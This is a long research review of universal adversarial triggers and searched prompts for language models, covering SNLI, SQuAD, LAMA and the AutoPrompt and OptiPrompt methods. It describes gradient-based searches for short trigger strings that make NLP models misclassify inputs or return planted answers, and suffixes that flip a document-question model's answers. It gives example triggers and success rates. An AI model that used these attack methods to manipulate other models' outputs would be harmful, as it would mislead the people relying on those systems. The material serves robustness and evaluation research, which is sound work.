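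They also tested the reverse by putting high-PMI words for contradiction in front of entailments, without any search. The Decomposable Attention model's accuracy fell to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked", compared with 0.15% for "nobody". Counting words in the dataset, without access to any model, would therefore have come within four points of the gradient search. "Tv" has no logical connection to contradiction and occurs in only 0.4% of SNLI's contradictions, yet it nearly determines the model's prediction.

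### Why the triggers transfer

The held-out model may have collapsed because all three models had learned the same artifact. They were trained on the same SNLI pairs, in which "nobody is" always signals contradiction, and any model that fits those pairs well is likely to learn this. The transfer is therefore good evidence that the trigger doesn't depend on a quirk of one model's weights, but no evidence that it reflects the task or something general about language. Testing whether it reflects the task would require a model that had learned the task from other data, which Wallace and colleagues left for future work.

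A search can find a dataset's artifacts without seeing any of its data, because the trained model has already learned them. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) used gradients to write artificial sentence pairs that a model assigned to a class with high confidence, then searched for triggers on those pairs. The pairs were nonsensical, but 400 of them gave triggers as strong as 9,000 real examples did. With either kind of data, the top trigger for entailments was "nobody", which cut ESIM's accuracy on entailments from 91% to 0.06%. It also cut the accuracy of a Decomposable Attention model, which the search had not used, to 0.18%. Singla and colleagues then generated hypotheses without premises. The triggers from this search, including "zebras" and "monkeys", also cut both models' accuracy to below 1%.

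Transfer weakens somewhat when the second model is very different from the first. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, searched for triggers on ESIM and tested them on ELECTRA-Small, a transformer that had trained on general text before SNLI. The triggers lowered accuracy from 90.2% to 25.8% on entailments and from 86.7% to 25.8% on neutral pairs. They also ran a control that Wallace and colleagues did not report for SNLI, putting random words from SNLI's vocabulary in front of the hypotheses. These words lowered accuracy to 71.2% on entailments and 84.0% on neutral pairs, and had no effect on contradictions. About 45 of the 64 points lost on entailments therefore come from the choice of word, and the rest from adding a word at all.

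Testing on a new dataset may not expose the artifact either, because the new dataset may share it. Gururangan and colleagues found that negation words also signal contradiction in MultiNLI, which other workers wrote to similar instructions from more varied texts. Hypotheses written by language models can give away the label too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting, 2024) reports that when GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B wrote new hypotheses for part of SNLI, classifiers that received only those hypotheses got 86 to 96% of the labels right. In a later experiment, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on the version written by GPT-4. That classifier cannot do the task, because it never sees the premise, but its higher score on the new dataset would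 look like generalization.

### Why contradictions resist

The best triggers for contradictions lower the three models' accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models recognize entailment mainly by word overlap between hypothesis and premise. A trigger is the same for every example, so it can't add the words of each premise. Overlap helps predict entailment in SNLI, since Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

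Verma and Agarwal offer a different explanation, that contradictions already contain giveaway words too strong for one more word in front to outweigh. In Poliak and colleagues' lists, the five most frequent giveaway words for contradiction occur 312 times in total, compared with 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. Verma and Agarwal argue from these totals and don't test the explanation directly by comparing contradictions with and without such words. Both explanations may be right, but under either one, high accuracy on contradictions under attack doesn't show that the models understand contradiction better than neutral or entailment.

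### How much the gradient adds

If a dataset contains many words that work as triggers, a simple search should be enough to find some. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a small replication of Wallace and colleagues' work, compared the gradient search with a simpler one that draws random words and keeps those that most affect the model's loss. The table shows the model's remaining accuracy, in percent, on the attacked examples.

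| Examples and target | No trigger | Random words, selected | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews to negative | 91.0 | 11.3 | 8.6 |
| Negative reviews to positive | 89.3 | 20.3 | 9.3 |
| Entailment to contradiction | 91.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Neutral to contradiction | 88.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Neutral to entailment | 88.1 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Contradiction to entailment | 79.5 | 66.7 | 66.1 |

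The accuracies may slightly overstate the effect on new examples because they come from the development set, which Wallace and colleagues' method also uses for the search. The gradient helped most in getting negative reviews classified as positive and neutral pairs as entailments, probably because fewer words cause those errors. In the other cases, the selected random words came within three points of the gradient's results.

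The search kept these random words because they worked, so they are not a control for artifacts. For neutral pairs, it returned "no", one of the best-known artifacts in SNLI. Verma and Agarwal's experiment used words that were not selected for their effect, which makes them a control and explains why their effect was so much smaller.

For movie reviews, Wallace and colleagues barred the search from using any word in a standard list of sentiment words. It returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Arockiaraj and colleagues report no such ban for their baselines. Their gradient search returned "sucks lifeless lifeless", and their random search returned "pointless sooooo lifeless". Adding these sentiment words to the start of a review makes it more negative, so some of the lost accuracy comes from the classifier responding correctly to the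 changed text.

A search selects whatever words change the output most. For sentiment, these are words of praise and blame, which are legitimate evidence of sentiment. The search selected oddities like an actor's name only after those words were banned. SNLI has no equivalent legitimate words, because the correct label depends on both sentences and no fixed word can determine it.

### Retraining the bias away

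If the triggers work because of the dataset, changing the dataset should make them less effective. Verma and Agarwal trained ELECTRA-Small further on 6,000 SNLI examples, putting triggers in front of half of the hypotheses while keeping the correct labels. Accuracy on examples with triggers rose from 25.8% to 90.1% for entailments and from 25.8% to 87.5% for neutral pairs. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell by less than two points for both labels. The small amount of training needed is consistent with the view that the weakness came from the data rather than the model's design. But the test used trigger words from the earlier search, and a new search on the retrained model might have found others.

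Román Jaimes created new training examples to counter the artifacts. For each of the 20 phrases that best predicted each label, he took training examples with that phrase in the hypothesis and had a language model make small edits to the premise until the label changed. For example, "The boys are outside" follows from a premise about two boys jumping on a trampoline, but contradicts the same premise with the word "inside" added. The hypothesis stays the same, so the phrase in it no longer predicts the label. Two language models checked the new pairs, and he discarded any they disagreed on.

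He measured consistency, the share of original-edited pairs in which the model labels both examples correctly. After training on a mixture of edited and ordinary examples, ELECTRA-Small's consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. The model still got at least one label wrong in almost a fifth of the pairs, and the test phrases were chosen by the same measure as those in training. The model may well still rely on other kinds of artifacts, such as sentence length.

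### Triggers that word counts don't explain

Wallace and colleagues also attacked models for SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are each a stretch of text from a given paragraph. They planted an answer, such as "new york" for "where" questions, at the start of every paragraph and searched for words to put around it. The attack counts as a success only if the model returns exactly the planted answer.

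To see whether word statistics could do the same job, they counted which words occur within four tokens of the true answers to each type of question. They drew twenty triggers at random from the words with the highest PMI and reported the best one. These are the success rates, in percent, on BiDAF, the model used in the search:

| Question | Planted answer alone | With high-PMI words | With searched words |
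|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 34.4 |
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 39.4 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 42.9 |

Adding the high-PMI words to the planted answer barely improved the attack, except on "who" questions. Some of the searched words do have high PMI, such as "because", which is in the trigger for "why" questions and has the highest PMI of any word before their answers. But the trigger for "who" questions contains "how", which never occurs just before an answer to such a question in the data. Word order also matters, since shuffling the words that surround the answer cut the success rate on "why" questions from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%.

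The models were still taking a shortcut, but one that word counts don't detect. When Wallace and colleagues reduced each question to its first word, such as "where?", the triggers succeeded every time for three types of question and 96% of the time for "why". The models select something of the right type in a suitable context and make little use of most of the question. The planted answer could also be changed without a new search, and the "where" trigger worked slightly better with "los angeles" than with "new york".

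These triggers also fitted the source model too closely. Deleting any token lowered the success rate on BiDAF, yet some deletions raised it on other models. On a version of BiDAF with ELMo vectors, deleting three of the six tokens before the planted answer raised the "why" trigger's success rate from 49.7% to 72.9%. Wallace and colleagues chose the deletions by querying the ELMo model, so part of the 23-point gain could be luck. With only 64 ways to delete from six tokens and 155 "why" questions, the union bound limits that part to about 15 points. The deleted tokens probably exploited quirks of BiDAF. Searching for triggers on two copies of BiDAF, trained from different random seeds, also improved transfer for most combinations of question type and model.

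Jev, a language model released by the company TypeSafe in 2026, takes a document and a developer's question and returns a probability for each possible answer instead of generating text. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) searched for one suffix for each of nine datasets, using ten documents per search. When added to documents not used in the search, the suffixes flipped 114 of 264 correct and confident answers (43%). A neutral, irrelevant note flipped none. Altered versions of the suffixes flipped at most 4%, so the effect depends on particular words in a particular order, whereas on SNLI dozens of single words were each enough to flip answers.

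The suffixes also worked on other datasets, each with its own question, but very unevenly. Across all 72 combinations, a suffix from one dataset flipped an average of 18% of the documents in another, but one suffix flipped 90 to 100% in five other datasets. Their questions ranged from whether a news item was about sports to whether a patent was about chemistry. A link between words and labels in one dataset can hardly explain such broad transfer, so a quirk in how Jev handles such text is the more likely cause. If so, the best of these suffixes should fail on a different model, but Liu and colleagues tested only Jev.

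## Prompts searched to retrieve facts

The trigger searches looked for words that make a classifier fail. Shin and colleagues also used token search to count the facts that a language model has learned from ordinary text. This raises a new concern, because the searched prompt may itself supply some of the right answers.

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test, LAMA ("language model analysis"). Each fact in LAMA has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, "born in" and Florence. Each relation has one handwritten template, such as "[subject] was born in ___". The model fills the blank, and its answer is scored as correct if its most probable word is the object. Later work mostly uses the part of LAMA from Wikidata, a public database of facts. This part has 41 relations and 34,039 facts, at most 1,000 per relation,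 and every object is a single token. The usual score is the accuracy within each relation, averaged over the relations. BERT-base, a masked language model from 2018, scored 31.1%.

### The lower-bound argument

Petroni and colleagues called such a score a lower bound on the model's knowledge, since another wording might retrieve facts that the template missed. They compared this to a database that stores a relation as "works-for" and returns nothing when a user asks for "is-working-for", even though it contains the information.

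Better prompts may give a better estimate of what a model knows. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) collected candidate prompts from Wikipedia sentences and by translating existing prompts into German and back. Choosing the candidate that scored highest on a separate training set of facts raised BERT-base's accuracy to 34.1%. A weighted combination of prompts reached 39.6%, which they described as a tighter lower bound on the model's knowledge. Using AutoPrompt with up to 1,000 training facts per relation, Shin and colleagues later reached 42.9% with five tokens and 43.3% with seven. They concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested.

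The argument also assumes that the prompt contributes no right answers of its own. If $K$ is the share of facts that the model holds and $A(t)$ is its accuracy with prompt $t$, then $A(t) \le K$ holds, and the best prompt gives the best bound, only under this assumption. A template that someone writes without looking at the data plausibly meets this condition, but a searched prompt meets it only if the training facts reveal nothing about the test facts. Jiang and colleagues and Shin and colleagues made sure that the two sets had no facts in common, which seemed to be enough, since knowing where Dante was born shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born.

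### What some facts reveal about others

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that the premise is false, using two simple predictors that contain no language model. They fitted both to Shin and colleagues' training facts and tested them on LAMA. The simpler one always gives the most common training answer for the relation and scored 17.3%. It does well because many relations have one very common answer. In LAMA, French is the answer to 60% of the questions about native languages, and Antarctica to 72% of those about continents.

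The other predictor, a naive Bayes classifier, also uses the words in the subject's name. For a relation $r$ and a subject with tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$, it picks the object $o$ with the highest value of

$$P(o \mid r) \prod_i P(w_i \mid o)$$

$P(o \mid r)$ is how common the object is for this relation, and $P(w_i \mid o)$ is how often the token occurs in the names of subjects with that object. This classifier scored 24.6%. On the relation "member of", it scored 59.6%, compared with 2.2% for always guessing the most common answer, because it learned that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. On "manufacturer", it scored 62.0%, compared with 8.9%, by learning that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

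Neither predictor has any information about an individual person or product beyond the name. Yet naive Bayes came within seven points of BERT with handwritten prompts. LAMA's test facts share Wikidata's skew, which is a dataset artifact, so a prompt can score well just by relying on it.

### One answer for every subject

For the relation "position held", AutoPrompt found the five-token prompt "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", which made BERT answer "bishop" for every subject in LAMA. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by barring proper nouns and all the training answers from the prompt. The search therefore couldn't use "bishop", but it could use "consecrated", and a five-token string is long enough to point to a single answer without naming it.

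On six relations, AutoPrompt's string led the model to give the most common answer in the training data more than 95% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last column comes from a control that Zhong and colleagues ran on a network with random weights, using a kind of prompt described below.

| Relation | Favored answer | Handwritten | AutoPrompt | Continuous prompt, random weights |
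|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | jazz | 0.8 | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| Position on team | midfielder | 0.5 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Position held | bishop | 8.0 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Instrument | piano | 7.6 | 23.1 | 10.6 |
| Occupation | politician | 0.6 | 13.6 | 14.3 |
| Employer | IBM | 6.8 | 7.8 | 6.3 |

Zhong and colleagues report that AutoPrompt scores 42.2% on LAMA, 11.1 points more than the handwritten prompts. These six relations account for 3.5 of those points. In the first three rows, AutoPrompt on a trained BERT scores exactly the same as a prompt for an untrained network.

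Milder searches have the same tendency. For the relation "position held", Jiang and colleagues' method changed the handwritten prompt "has the position of" to "has the position of a". The extra word raised the share of subjects for which BERT answered "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%, although "bishop" is the correct answer for only 27.3%.

Jiang and colleagues had noticed the skew and reported a stricter score that gives each distinct answer equal weight. Always choosing the most common answer gets 22.0% on the ordinary score but 2.2% on the stricter one. Their best single prompts raised BERT-base's ordinary score by three points but left its stricter score at 22.8%. BERT-large gained 7.1 points on the ordinary score and 2.4 on the stricter one. The weighted combination raised BERT-base to 26.6% on the stricter score, so the skew doesn't account for everything their search found.

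### Continuous prompts and random networks

Zhong and colleagues also proposed a stronger search, OptiPrompt, which drops the requirement that a prompt consist of real tokens. It adjusts the prompt's input embeddings directly (768 numbers per position in BERT-base), so its prompts are continuous and usually match no words in the vocabulary. With the model's weights fixed, gradient descent minimizes the loss

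$$-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(o_i \mid s_i, \mathbf{v})$$

Here $n$ is the number of training facts for the relation, $s_i$ and $o_i$ are the subject and object of the $i$-th fact, and $\mathbf{v}$ stands for the prompt's vectors. The loss is small when the model gives the correct objects high probability. Initializing the vectors from the handwritten prompt worked best, reaching 48.6%, compared with 47.6% for five randomly initialized vectors.

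To find out how much of this a prompt could learn from the training facts, Zhong and colleagues repeated the searches on two damaged versions of BERT. In one, they replaced only the token embeddings with random numbers, which removes what the model knows about individual words but keeps its trained layers. This resembles Hewitt and Liang's control task, except that it scrambles the inputs and leaves the labels alone, so the link between "football" and FIFA survives. In the other version, they randomized all the weights. They also fine-tuned both versions, adjusting every weight on the training facts, to estimate how much there was to learn. Averaging their results over the 41 relations gives these accuracies, in percent:

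| Version of BERT | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random embeddings | 4.0 | 20.3 | 25.8 |
| All weights random | 0.0 | 16.6 | 21.0 |

A network with random weights holds no facts, so every correct answer in the bottom row comes from the training data. OptiPrompt got most of its correct answers there by giving the most common answer. On "languages spoken", though, it got 25.3% right by answering English for some subjects and French for others, although the most common answer was right for only 7.3%. Fine-tuning exploited the training data even more, getting the manufacturer right for 70.2% of products.

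A control with random weights can show that a method learns from the training data, but a score of zero, like AutoPrompt's, doesn't rule this out. Zhong and colleagues think that the random network is simply too hard for AutoPrompt to search. On the trained model, the same method found the six prompts in the table above. "Consecrated" can only lead to "bishop" in a model that has already learned to associate the two words. Training thus makes the skew easier for the search to exploit, much as Li and colleagues found that a prompt could memorize random tags by using a trained model's abilities.

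The controls can also support a claim that one model knows more facts than another. On a slightly smaller test set, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% on BERT-base and 52.7% on BERT-large. With random weights, BERT-large did slightly worse than BERT-base (19.3% against 19.9%), so a greater capacity to learn from the training facts probably doesn't explain BERT-large's lead. Zhong and colleagues suggest that BERT-large may store one or two percent more of the facts.

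### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues then split LAMA into "easy" facts, which naive Bayes or either of the fine-tuned random networks predicts, and "hard" facts, which are the rest.

| Facts | Handwritten | Jiang and colleagues' | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| All (34,039) | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

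AutoPrompt gains 26.7 points over the handwritten prompts on the easy facts and 2.4 on the hard ones. Multiplying each gain by the number of facts gives

$$0.267 \times 10{,}546 \approx 2{,}816 \qquad 0.024 \times 23{,}493 \approx 564$$

Easy facts therefore account for about 2,816 of the 3,380 additional correct answers, or five sixths. This is approximate because the percentages are averages over relations of different sizes. Adding up the published results relation by relation gives about 3,340 more correct answers on easy facts and 770 on hard ones, so 81% are on easy facts. For OptiPrompt, the same sum gives about 4,210 more on easy facts and 1,990 on hard ones, so 68% are on easy facts.

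The remaining gain on hard facts is also uneven. AutoPrompt did worse than the handwritten prompts on the hard facts of 17 relations, and about 320 of its 770 extra correct answers come from a single relation, citizenship. The handwritten template there is "[subject] is ___ citizen", where an adjective fits better than a country name. For the Norwegian Jens Evensen, BERT predicted "Danish", but LAMA only accepts the name of a country, and the template scored zero on the whole relation. AutoPrompt got 43.1% of the hard citizenship facts right, while Jiang and colleagues' method, which returned the readable "is a citizen of", got 31.9%. As the lower-bound argument predicts, a better prompt retrieved knowledge that a bad one missed, but most of the improvement didn't require a gibberish prompt.

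A searched prompt can also miss facts that a handwritten one retrieves. On the hard facts about musical instruments, accuracy fell from 7.5% with the handwritten prompt to 0.8% with the one that nearly always yields "piano". AutoPrompt also did worse on the two relations between countries or regions and their capitals, scoring 58.0% against 68.0% for the handwritten prompts. Two relations are a small sample, but guessing helps least on them, because almost every subject has a different answer and the most common one is right only 0.2% of the time. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for these relations and that a search has trouble finding them.

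### What the split cannot settle

The training facts could explain five sixths of the gain, but they may explain less. BERT may already encode some of the easy facts. Handwritten prompts, which had no access to the training facts, got 41.5% of the easy facts right, including that BMW makes the BMW E9. A searched prompt that gets another easy fact right may have retrieved real knowledge, and the score does not distinguish this from a lucky guess.

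The hard subset contains the facts that three particular predictors missed, and Zhong and colleagues point out that a better predictor might still find patterns in it. Even so, OptiPrompt beat AutoPrompt by 6.3 points on hard facts, nearly as much as on easy ones. The researchers conclude that OptiPrompt is better both at learning from the training facts and at drawing facts out of the model. That seems fair, and it means searched prompts do raise the estimate of what BERT knows, but by much less than their headline scores suggest.

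LAMA-UHN is a version of the test without many of the facts that BERT could guess from the subject's name, such as an Italian birthplace for someone with an Italian-sounding name. AutoPrompt keeps most of its lead there, scoring 31.3% against 21.8% for handwritten prompts. But always giving the most common answer scores 23.8%, which is also higher than the handwritten prompts. The filter leaves in place the skew toward common answers, which is what AutoPrompt exploits most.

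### Bias in handwritten prompts

Handwritten prompts, the baseline so far, may also exploit dataset artifacts. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built WIKI-UNI, a set of Wikidata facts with the same 41 relations as LAMA, in which every answer to a relation is equally common. With handwritten prompts, BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI. Its predictions were still concentrated on a few answers. The five most common correct answers cover 48% of the facts in LAMA and 8% in WIKI-UNI, but the model's five most frequent answers made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI.

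Cao and colleagues also hid the subject and ran the rest of the prompt alone, as in "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, the distribution of answers correlated above 0.6 with the distribution when the subject was present. They call this guided guessing, in which the prompt determines the likely answers and the subject slightly shifts the choice among them.

The drop on WIKI-UNI probably overstates how much of the LAMA score comes from guessing. WIKI-UNI makes all the answers equally common, which gives rare answers more weight, and Petroni and colleagues found that BERT does better on objects that occur often in its training text. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore occur because BERT has learned less about obscure places.

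For searched prompts, Cao and colleagues measured how far the subject-free distribution lies from LAMA's true answers, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

| Prompts | Accuracy on LAMA (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 30.36 | 12.27 |
| Jiang and colleagues' | 39.49 | 10.40 |
| AutoPrompt | 40.36 | 10.27 |

With higher-scoring prompts, the model's predictions were closer to the distribution of answers in the dataset even before it received a subject. For work location, the best prompt from Jiang and colleagues' collection was "was born in", which scored 40.25% although it doesn't mention work, while the handwritten "used to work in" scored 11.01%. Cao and colleagues conclude that the searches optimized the fit between prompt and dataset instead of the ability to retrieve facts. Their evidence doesn't quite support so strong a claim,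 since a prompt that correctly specifies a country as the answer also moves the predictions closer to the dataset's answers. That improvement was legitimate for the citizenship template, and OptiPrompt's gains on hard facts also suggest that searches do more than fit the skew in the dataset.

A follow-up dispenses with the search for a best prompt. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, wrote at least five equivalent prompts for each of 32 relations. BERT-large averaged 46.73% with the best prompt for each relation and 23.45% with the worst. The name of the subject mattered as well: BERT gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". They therefore propose averaging accuracy over many prompts and names:

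$$P(E \mid do(M = m), r) = \sum_{p,\,x} P(p, x)\, P(E \mid m, r, p, x)$$

Here, $E$ is the model's performance, $m$ is the model, $r$ is the relation, $p$ is a prompt and $x$ is a fact with a particular choice of names. The notation $do(M = m)$ means choosing the model while removing its incidental links to the test, such as a habit of phrasing it shares with one prompt. In practice, the researchers sample prompts and names and weight them equally.

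They checked the method by ranking eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations. The most common ranking came up only 5.5% of the time with randomly chosen prompts and names, but 68.5% of the time with averaging. Unlike the lower bound, the average measures how well a model does with typical wording, and a single prompt that happens to fit the dataset can't dominate it. But averaging doesn't remove a preference that all the prompts share, and the 2022 analysis leaves out searched prompts.

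### Probes that control for guessing

Later work tries to separate recall from guessing for individual facts. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) asked models about invented people. The models had nothing to recall about these people, so a confident answer must rely on a cue such as the sound of the name or the wording of the prompt. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five rephrasings of the question. They also checked 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that researchers had therefore used as examples of what it knows. The model probably relied on such a cue for 510 of these, and 365 concern subjects so obscure that it is unlikely to have memorized them.

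A LAMA score mixes patterns the model learned from its training text with patterns the prompt search took from Wikidata. A model that places Astrid Lindgren's birth in Sweden because the name sounds Swedish is guessing from the first kind of pattern. If it answers "bishop" because the prompt contains "consecrated", it is relying on the second. Only the name-based guess is evidence of what the model learned about the world, and even that is not knowledge of the person.

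Other tests change the candidate answers. *BEAR* (2024) is a set of facts built to avoid skewed answers and bias from the templates. If the candidates are equally common, a prompt that always favors the same one does no better than chance. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) builds on *BEAR* and gives the model a true answer and several plausible wrong ones. The model assigns a probability to each complete statement, and the most probable one counts as its answer. The method also checks whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a study of how facts carry over between languages, uses both hard and random sets of candidates to separate precise knowledge from reliance on shallow cues.

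The correction can also be part of the search. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş et al., 2023), a survey of this research, describes a method that trains the prompt to make all possible objects equally probable when the subject is missing, and the correct object more probable when the subject is present. A prompt like the one that yields "bishop" for everyone would fail the first condition.

Balanced answers and neutral prompts control for the most common answer, but not for the patterns that naive Bayes found in names. On "member of", naive Bayes did far better than always guessing the most common training answer because it relied on words like "football". A search on balanced data could still learn links between words in names and answers from its training facts. Detecting this would require a control like the random networks or a test on invented subjects.

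## AutoPrompt strings on a new dataset and a new model

On factual recall, much of AutoPrompt's lead came from the skewed distribution of answers in LAMA. Shin and colleagues concluded from their classification results that masked language models have an inherent ability to judge sentiment and do natural language inference. They reasoned that this ability must come from pretraining, because a searched string adds no parameters.

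Shin and colleagues used SST-2, which consists of positive and negative movie reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and SICK-E, which has about 10,000 sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI. More than half of the SICK-E pairs are neutral, so they also tested a balanced version. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with a linear probing classifier and a fine-tuned model for comparison.

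| Model and method | SST-2 | SICK-E, standard | SICK-E, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | | 56.7 | 33.3 |
| BERT, handwritten prompt | 63.2 | | |
| BERT, AutoPrompt | 82.3 | 62.3 | 55.4 |
| RoBERTa, handwritten prompt | 85.2 | | |
| RoBERTa, AutoPrompt | 91.4 | 65.0 | 69.3 |
| RoBERTa, linear probe | 88.8 | 72.6 | 49.4 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 93.5 | 86.7 | 84.0 |

This was a striking result in 2020, since a five-word string brought an unmodified RoBERTa within about two points of a fine-tuned BERT on SST-2. But the comparison with the handwritten prompt did not control for the number of label words. The handwritten prompt, "this movie was ___", had one per class ("terrible" and "fantastic"), whereas the search could choose up to five per class from the data. Extra label words raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about ten points, so they alone could account for the searched prompt's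 six-point lead.

The search also needed many labeled reviews. When *RLPrompt* reran AutoPrompt with only 16 training examples per class, it scored 75.0% on SST-2, compared with 82.8% for a handwritten prompt. Over seven classification datasets, AutoPrompt averaged 56.7%, compared with 68.6% for handwritten prompts.

On balanced SICK-E, RoBERTa was right 84.9% of the time when it predicted contradiction, but only 65.1% for entailment and 57.3% for neutral. Shin and colleagues suggest that contradiction is easier to express in ordinary words. The label words they list for it are "nobody" and "nor", while those for the other two labels are mostly word fragments. In their example, the second sentence is "There is no dog wrestling and hugging". A model could fill the blank with "nobody" because that sentence contains "no", without comparing it to the first sentence. This would be the SNLI artifact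 again. Testing the model on the second sentence alone would show how often this happens.

Shin and colleagues also tested prompts on RTE, another inference dataset, and QQP, a dataset of paraphrased questions. Neither handwritten nor searched prompts did much better than chance. The researchers decline to conclude that BERT lacks these abilities, which is consistent with treating a prompt's score as a lower bound. But if masked language models have a general inference ability that a prompt can elicit, it is odd that searched prompts elicited it on SICK-E and not on RTE.

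### From one inference dataset to another

Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, took strings found on one inference dataset and used them unchanged on another. The datasets were CommitmentBank (CB), a corpus of short texts, and MultiNLI (MNLI). Using Shin and colleagues' code and RoBERTa-large, they searched for ten-token strings on 200 examples at a time, four times per dataset. For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole model with a handwritten prompt on the same number of examples. These are the average accuracies in percent:

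| Method | Examples from | Tested on CB | Tested on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | CB | 68.3 | 36.1 |
| AutoPrompt | MNLI | 42.9 | 37.7 |
| Handwritten prompt, fine-tuned model | CB | 95.1 | 43.4 |
| Handwritten prompt, fine-tuned model | MNLI | 43.8 | 65.5 |

The CB strings' accuracy on MNLI was close to chance, which is about a third with three labels. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that AutoPrompt's strings generalize poorly across datasets. Their figures don't support the further claim that the search picked up artifacts of CB.

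For one thing, strings searched on MNLI itself scored only 37.7%, so the imported strings were just 1.6 points worse than the native ones. With 200 examples, AutoPrompt hardly works on MNLI at all, and this explains most of the 32-point fall. In the other direction, MNLI strings scored 25 points less on CB than CB's own strings did, but they had barely worked on MNLI either. (Ishibashi and colleagues list this case as a 12% loss, although accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9%.)

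The fine-tuned model used no token search, yet its accuracy also fell, from 95.1% to 43.4%. It lost 54% of its original accuracy, compared with 47% for AutoPrompt. But AutoPrompt lost 92% of its advantage over guessing, which would score 33.3%, while the fine-tuned model lost 84%.

The two methods are also not directly comparable. Fine-tuning changed all 355 million weights, after which the handwritten prompt hardly mattered on CB: the model still scored 94.6% with all of the prompt's tokens deleted. So it was mainly the tuned weights that failed to carry over to MNLI. Isolating the effect of the search would require running the handwritten prompt on an unmodified model, which Ishibashi and colleagues did not do. Both methods learned something from 200 CB examples that was of little use on MNLI, and a bias in those examples could explain this as well as a fault in the search could.

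Shuffling the ten tokens cut AutoPrompt's accuracy on CB from 68.3% to 54.2%, about as much as deleting seven of them at random (54.8%). Shuffling the handwritten prompt lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by only two points, as expected if the model hardly used the prompt. The 68.3% was measured on test examples, so the order of the tokens helped on new CB data and was not just a chance fit to the 200 examples. But sensitivity to order isn't evidence of an artifact, since ordinary sentences also depend on word order.

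Another of their tests checks more directly for reliance on artifacts. Two annotators edited the hypotheses of 100 sentence pairs to reverse the label, for example from contradiction to entailment. On the CB pairs, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 41.8% and AutoPrompt's from 54.5% to 42.3%. Ishibashi and colleagues call AutoPrompt more robust because its accuracy fell less, but it started much lower, and both ended up at about the same level. The fine-tuned model, at least, must have relied heavily on cues that stay the same when the label changes.

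### From one model to another

In *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) kept the data fixed and changed the model. They searched for five-token strings on 15 models, using the LAMA relations, and tried each model's strings on all the others. The test set was 25,358 LAMA facts whose answers are in every model's vocabulary. Always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 26.9%. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models. Its last column is for strings from a search that used BERT-base and T5-large together.

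| Tested on | Handwritten | Model's own strings | BERT-base's strings | BERT–T5 strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.8 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 41.1 |
| BERT-large | 35.8 | 49.5 | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.6 | 44.1 | 37.8 | 38.6 |
| T5-large | 28.2 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 44.5 |
| GPT-2 | 7.2 | 11.4 | 4.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.0 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 19.7 |

The AutoPrompt strings found using BERT-base scored almost as well on BERT-large, but they fell to 32.3% on T5-large and 4.7% on GPT-2. Their average score across all 15 models was 26.9%, no better than always giving the most common answer.

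Much of the fall on GPT-2 seems to come from the model itself, since even its own strings scored only 11.4%. On GPT-2 XL, BERT-base's strings did better than the native ones. They also beat LAMA's handwritten templates on 12 of the 14 other models, so they would usually have been the better choice for someone who couldn't run a search on the target model. But they beat always guessing the most common answer on only seven of the 14, and they probably work partly by carrying over the skew in the data. For example, a string that contains "consecrated" should push any model that has learned the word towards "bishop".

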